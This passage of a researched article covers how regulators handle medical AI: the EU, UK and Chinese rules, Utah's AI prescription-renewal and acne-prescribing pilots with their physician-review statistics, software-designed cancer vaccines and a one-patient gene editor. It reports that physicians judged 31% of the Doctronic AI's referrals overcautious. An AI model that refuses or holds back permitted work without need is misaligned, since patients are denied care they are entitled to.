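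These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow older European rules that put much advisory software in the lowest class and let its maker declare compliance without outside assessment. In 2022 the government announced plans to move more of this software into higher classes. Stricter monitoring duties took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, and that September the regulator launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

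China puts more weight on a doctor's personal involvement. Its 2022 rules for online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Software can also need approval as a medical device. Under 2021 guidance, AI that analyses data from medical devices to support doctors' decisions belongs in the highest-risk class if its algorithm is not yet well established.

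These regulatory systems rely on human review to very different degrees. For a sepsis policy like the AI Clinician, FDA would probably not exempt the software on the grounds that a doctor reviews its suggestions, because the decisions are urgent, so the maker would need performance data. In the EU, the same software would probably be in class III because a badly wrong dose can kill. Its maker would need clinical evidence and might later also have to build in human oversight. China's online rule makes a doctor responsible for each prescription, but a doctor who accepts a suggestion after a few seconds could still comply.

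Regulators could ask for evidence of how well doctors review the software's recommendations. FDA's discussion paper suggests benchmarking, among other abilities, how the software communicates, including whether it encourages automation bias. A maker could test this by giving doctors a mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations and reporting how many of the wrong ones they accepted.

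## Approving a process instead of each treatment

A regulator can also approve the process that produces treatments instead of reviewing each treatment. Utah is trying this with AI systems that write prescriptions. Developers of cancer vaccines and gene therapies made for a single patient need something similar, because nobody can run an ordinary trial of a product that only one person will receive.

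### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend certain state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026, the office and Doctronic announced a one-year pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 eligible drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

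Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their current medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a second pilot, in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app scores the acne from a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The pilot is open only to adults with mild or moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system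 among the exclusions.

Physicians check less of the AI's work as each pilot proceeds. The last two rows of the table show the highest plausible error rate, calculated with the rule of three, if the physicians judged every case correctly and found no errors.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
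| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physician reviews a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Error rate still possible after a clean first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
| Error rate still possible after two clean stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 patients in total. Some early coverage, including Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, reported that they would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would take 2,250 reviews across the nine classes. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only six or seven would be taking one of the five that prevent blood clots. Even if all of those renewals were correct, the true error rate for that class could be over a third.

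The monthly samples may not reveal many errors either. If Doctronic's AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and got 1% of them wrong, a 5% sample would contain no wrong renewals about 60% of the time.

### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious.

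Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a more favorable result, that at least one of two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second review of the approved renewals would probably have raised doubts about some of those too.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known anything was missing. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun. Comparing rates of agreement is sensible when experts differ, but it doesn't show how the patients fared.

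After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases.

Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went out. The published results therefore can't show how the AI performs without that review.

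### The objections and the replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

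The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before that changed. This answers the concern about the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to later phases.

Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen made a broader case against the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. They first ask whether the AI is legally a medical device. If it is, FDA would normally have to authorise it before anyone used it, even in a pilot, and it doesn't appear to have been reviewed. They also ask whether software can legally prescribe at all. Gerke explains in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that federal law requires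 a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which she takes to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions.

Utah can't settle either question, because its agreement with Doctronic waives only state rules. FDA had taken no enforcement action when Gerke spoke. When the pilot began, the agency declined to comment on it, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The companies can therefore continue, but FDA's inaction doesn't establish that the pilot is legal.

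Gerke and her co-authors accept that automatic renewal may help in narrowly defined situations. But people also stop taking their medicines because of cost, side effects or a complicated schedule, which faster renewal doesn't fix. The AI may also lack information about changes in a patient's health, and Gerke thinks it would be dangerous to include drugs whose doses must be tailored to the individual.

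Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many people in Utah would take their medicine more reliably because of the AI. The state could find out by giving a random half of applicants access to the AI and comparing how regularly the two groups collect their drugs.

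The state's fullest reply is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the AI should have to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not the latest kidney test or a doctor's note. The memorandum concedes that this missing information matters most in chronic illness, but says that many doctors also renew prescriptions without a full record and that Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either.

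It also relied on the drug list being narrow. Several clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, and it was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet it included chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the same memorandum recommends a recent blood test, and certain drugs that prevent clots, for which the memorandum recommends up-to-date laboratory values. The list also included flecainide, which increased deaths among heart attack survivors in the CAST trial. The office proposed removing flecainide after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The state's slides mention one drug removed, while HealthDay reports two.

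The office also found problems in Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. Individual patients would have been unlikely to spot either problem, so reviewing the process was useful, although it would have been more useful before launch.

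Nolla's case for its own pilot is stronger on risk. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the side effects of acne creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. Patients can see these effects and stop using the cream. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins that send patients who aren't improving to a clinician. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that an AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as a human, and doubts that it can. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The licensing board met Nolla before approval this time, and a physician it chose will oversee the reviews.

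The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in October the state also approved pilots for another company's AI to renew prescriptions and for a third company's AI to write exercise plans for pelvic floor problems.

### Cancer vaccines made for one patient

A prescription renewal at least involves a drug that many people have taken before, but each personalised cancer vaccine is a new product, and software largely determines what goes into it.

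Cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called HLA, and the immune system's T cells can attack a cell that displays an abnormal fragment. HLA molecules differ between people, and each type holds only certain fragments. The software therefore takes each mutation in the tumour, lists the protein fragments that contain it, and predicts how well each would bind to the patient's HLA types. It also considers how active the mutated gene is in the tumour, then ranks the candidates. The predictions usually come from neural networks trained on laboratory measurements of binding.

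Most individual predictions are wrong. In 2020 the Tumor Neoantigen Selection Alliance published a test in which many research teams ranked targets from the same tumour data. The alliance then tested 608 of these targets, and the patients' T cells recognised 37, or about 6%. A vaccine with 34 targets can still work. If each target had an independent 6% chance of success, about two would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.94³⁴, or about 88%. This estimate is rough, because the test looked for T cells that patients already had, whereas a vaccine can produce new ones, and one good target may not control a tumour.

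Merck and Moderna's vaccine, intismeran autogene, uses the same messenger RNA chemistry, fat particles and manufacturing steps for every patient, but the sequence that codes for the targets is new each time. The manufacturer can test each batch for purity and check that it contains the intended sequence, but these tests can't show that the software chose good targets.

A randomised trial can test the whole process, including the software. Weber and colleagues reported one in *The Lancet* in 2024. It followed 157 people after surgery to remove high-risk melanoma. Everyone received pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, and two-thirds also received the vaccine. After 18 months, 79% of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 62% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of recurrence or death, had a 95% confidence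 interval of 0.31 to 1.02, which narrowly includes 1, the value for no effect. The five-year results, which the companies announced in January 2026, are better evidence of a benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.51 and an interval of 0.29 to 0.89.

Each vaccinated patient in that trial received a different vaccine. The result supports the policy of sequencing a melanoma, choosing targets this way and making the vaccine, but it doesn't show whether the software chose well for any one patient.

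The result may also not apply to other cancers. Melanomas tend to have many mutations for the software to choose from, while pancreatic tumours have far fewer. In an early trial of a different personalised vaccine for pancreatic cancer, published in *Nature* in 2023, 8 of 16 patients developed a measurable T-cell response. Those eight went longer without a recurrence, but people whose immune systems respond to a vaccine may be healthier to begin with. A blood test for the response is still useful as a surrogate, because it can show, before the cancer returns, that a particular vaccine has failed.

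### A gene editor for one infant

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug made only for him. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, which keeps the liver from clearing ammonia properly and kills about half of affected babies in early infancy. Researchers designed the drug without relying on an AI to choose it, but it raises the same question of how to judge a product with one user.

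The drug contains messenger RNA for an enzyme that changes a single letter of DNA, and a guide RNA that leads the enzyme to KJ's mutation. Fat particles carry both to the liver. The team developed it in about six months and tested it in cells and animals before giving KJ a low first dose. Musunuru, Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that over the next seven weeks he could eat more protein and needed half as much of a medicine that removes nitrogen. They didn't take a liver biopsy, which would have been risky for him, so they couldn't directly measure how many cells the drug had corrected.

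Nobody knows exactly how KJ would have done without the drug. But a child with this condition is unlikely to start tolerating more protein on less medicine spontaneously, so his improvement is much stronger evidence that a treatment worked than the survival of one sepsis patient. Still, he is only one child, followed for a short time, and an unwanted edit elsewhere in his DNA could take years to cause harm.

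In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then leading officials at the FDA, proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments like this. The developer would have to identify the specific biological cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it, and know how untreated patients usually fare. It would also have to confirm that the treatment reached its target and show that patients improved. After success in several consecutive patients, each given a different version of the treatment, the FDA could move towards approving the product for sale. The developer would then keep collecting data on lasting benefit and unwanted edits.

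FDA issued draft guidance on this approach in February 2026, mainly for gene editing and drugs that act on RNA. Draft guidance isn't binding, and it can't remove the legal requirement for substantial evidence that a drug works. But under the proposal, the known course of the disease could largely replace a comparison group in that evidence.

### What carries over to the next patient

Suppose the Philadelphia team treats another child with a liver disease caused by a different mutation. If it uses the same fat particles, enzyme and dose, KJ's results provide some evidence about how well the next child will tolerate them. They provide little evidence about the new guide RNA, which could lead the enzyme to the wrong place in the DNA, so the team has to test each guide in the laboratory. Correcting a different gene may also help the patient less. If the treatment has to reach the brain instead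 of the liver, KJ's results are mostly irrelevant even to delivery.

Treating only a few patients reveals little about rare harms. If five children in a row had no serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would escape harm about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes the five cases are comparable, which is doubtful if each child received a different guide RNA. Much of the assurance therefore has to come from laboratory tests and knowledge of the mechanism, whereas a vaccine trial can rely more on patients' outcomes.

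The vaccine trial's average result applies best to someone with a similar cancer whose HLA types were well represented in the software's training data. It applies less well to a patient with a rare HLA type or a tumour with very few mutations. The software will still rank the available fragments and the factory can still make a flawless vial, so neither step necessarily reveals that this patient is outside the range where the process has worked.

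The software and scope of Utah's pilots can change, even though the pilots involve no new ingredients. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warning about "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals overcautious.

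The earlier reviews would be less useful for judging the new version's extra approvals. Those would go to patients whom the old version sent to a doctor, so the record of correct renewals would include almost nobody like them. Before letting the new version act alone, Utah could have physicians review the first 250 renewals that the old version would have referred. If Doctronic adds injectable drugs, as Pavelle hopes, those would need a new set of physician reviews too.
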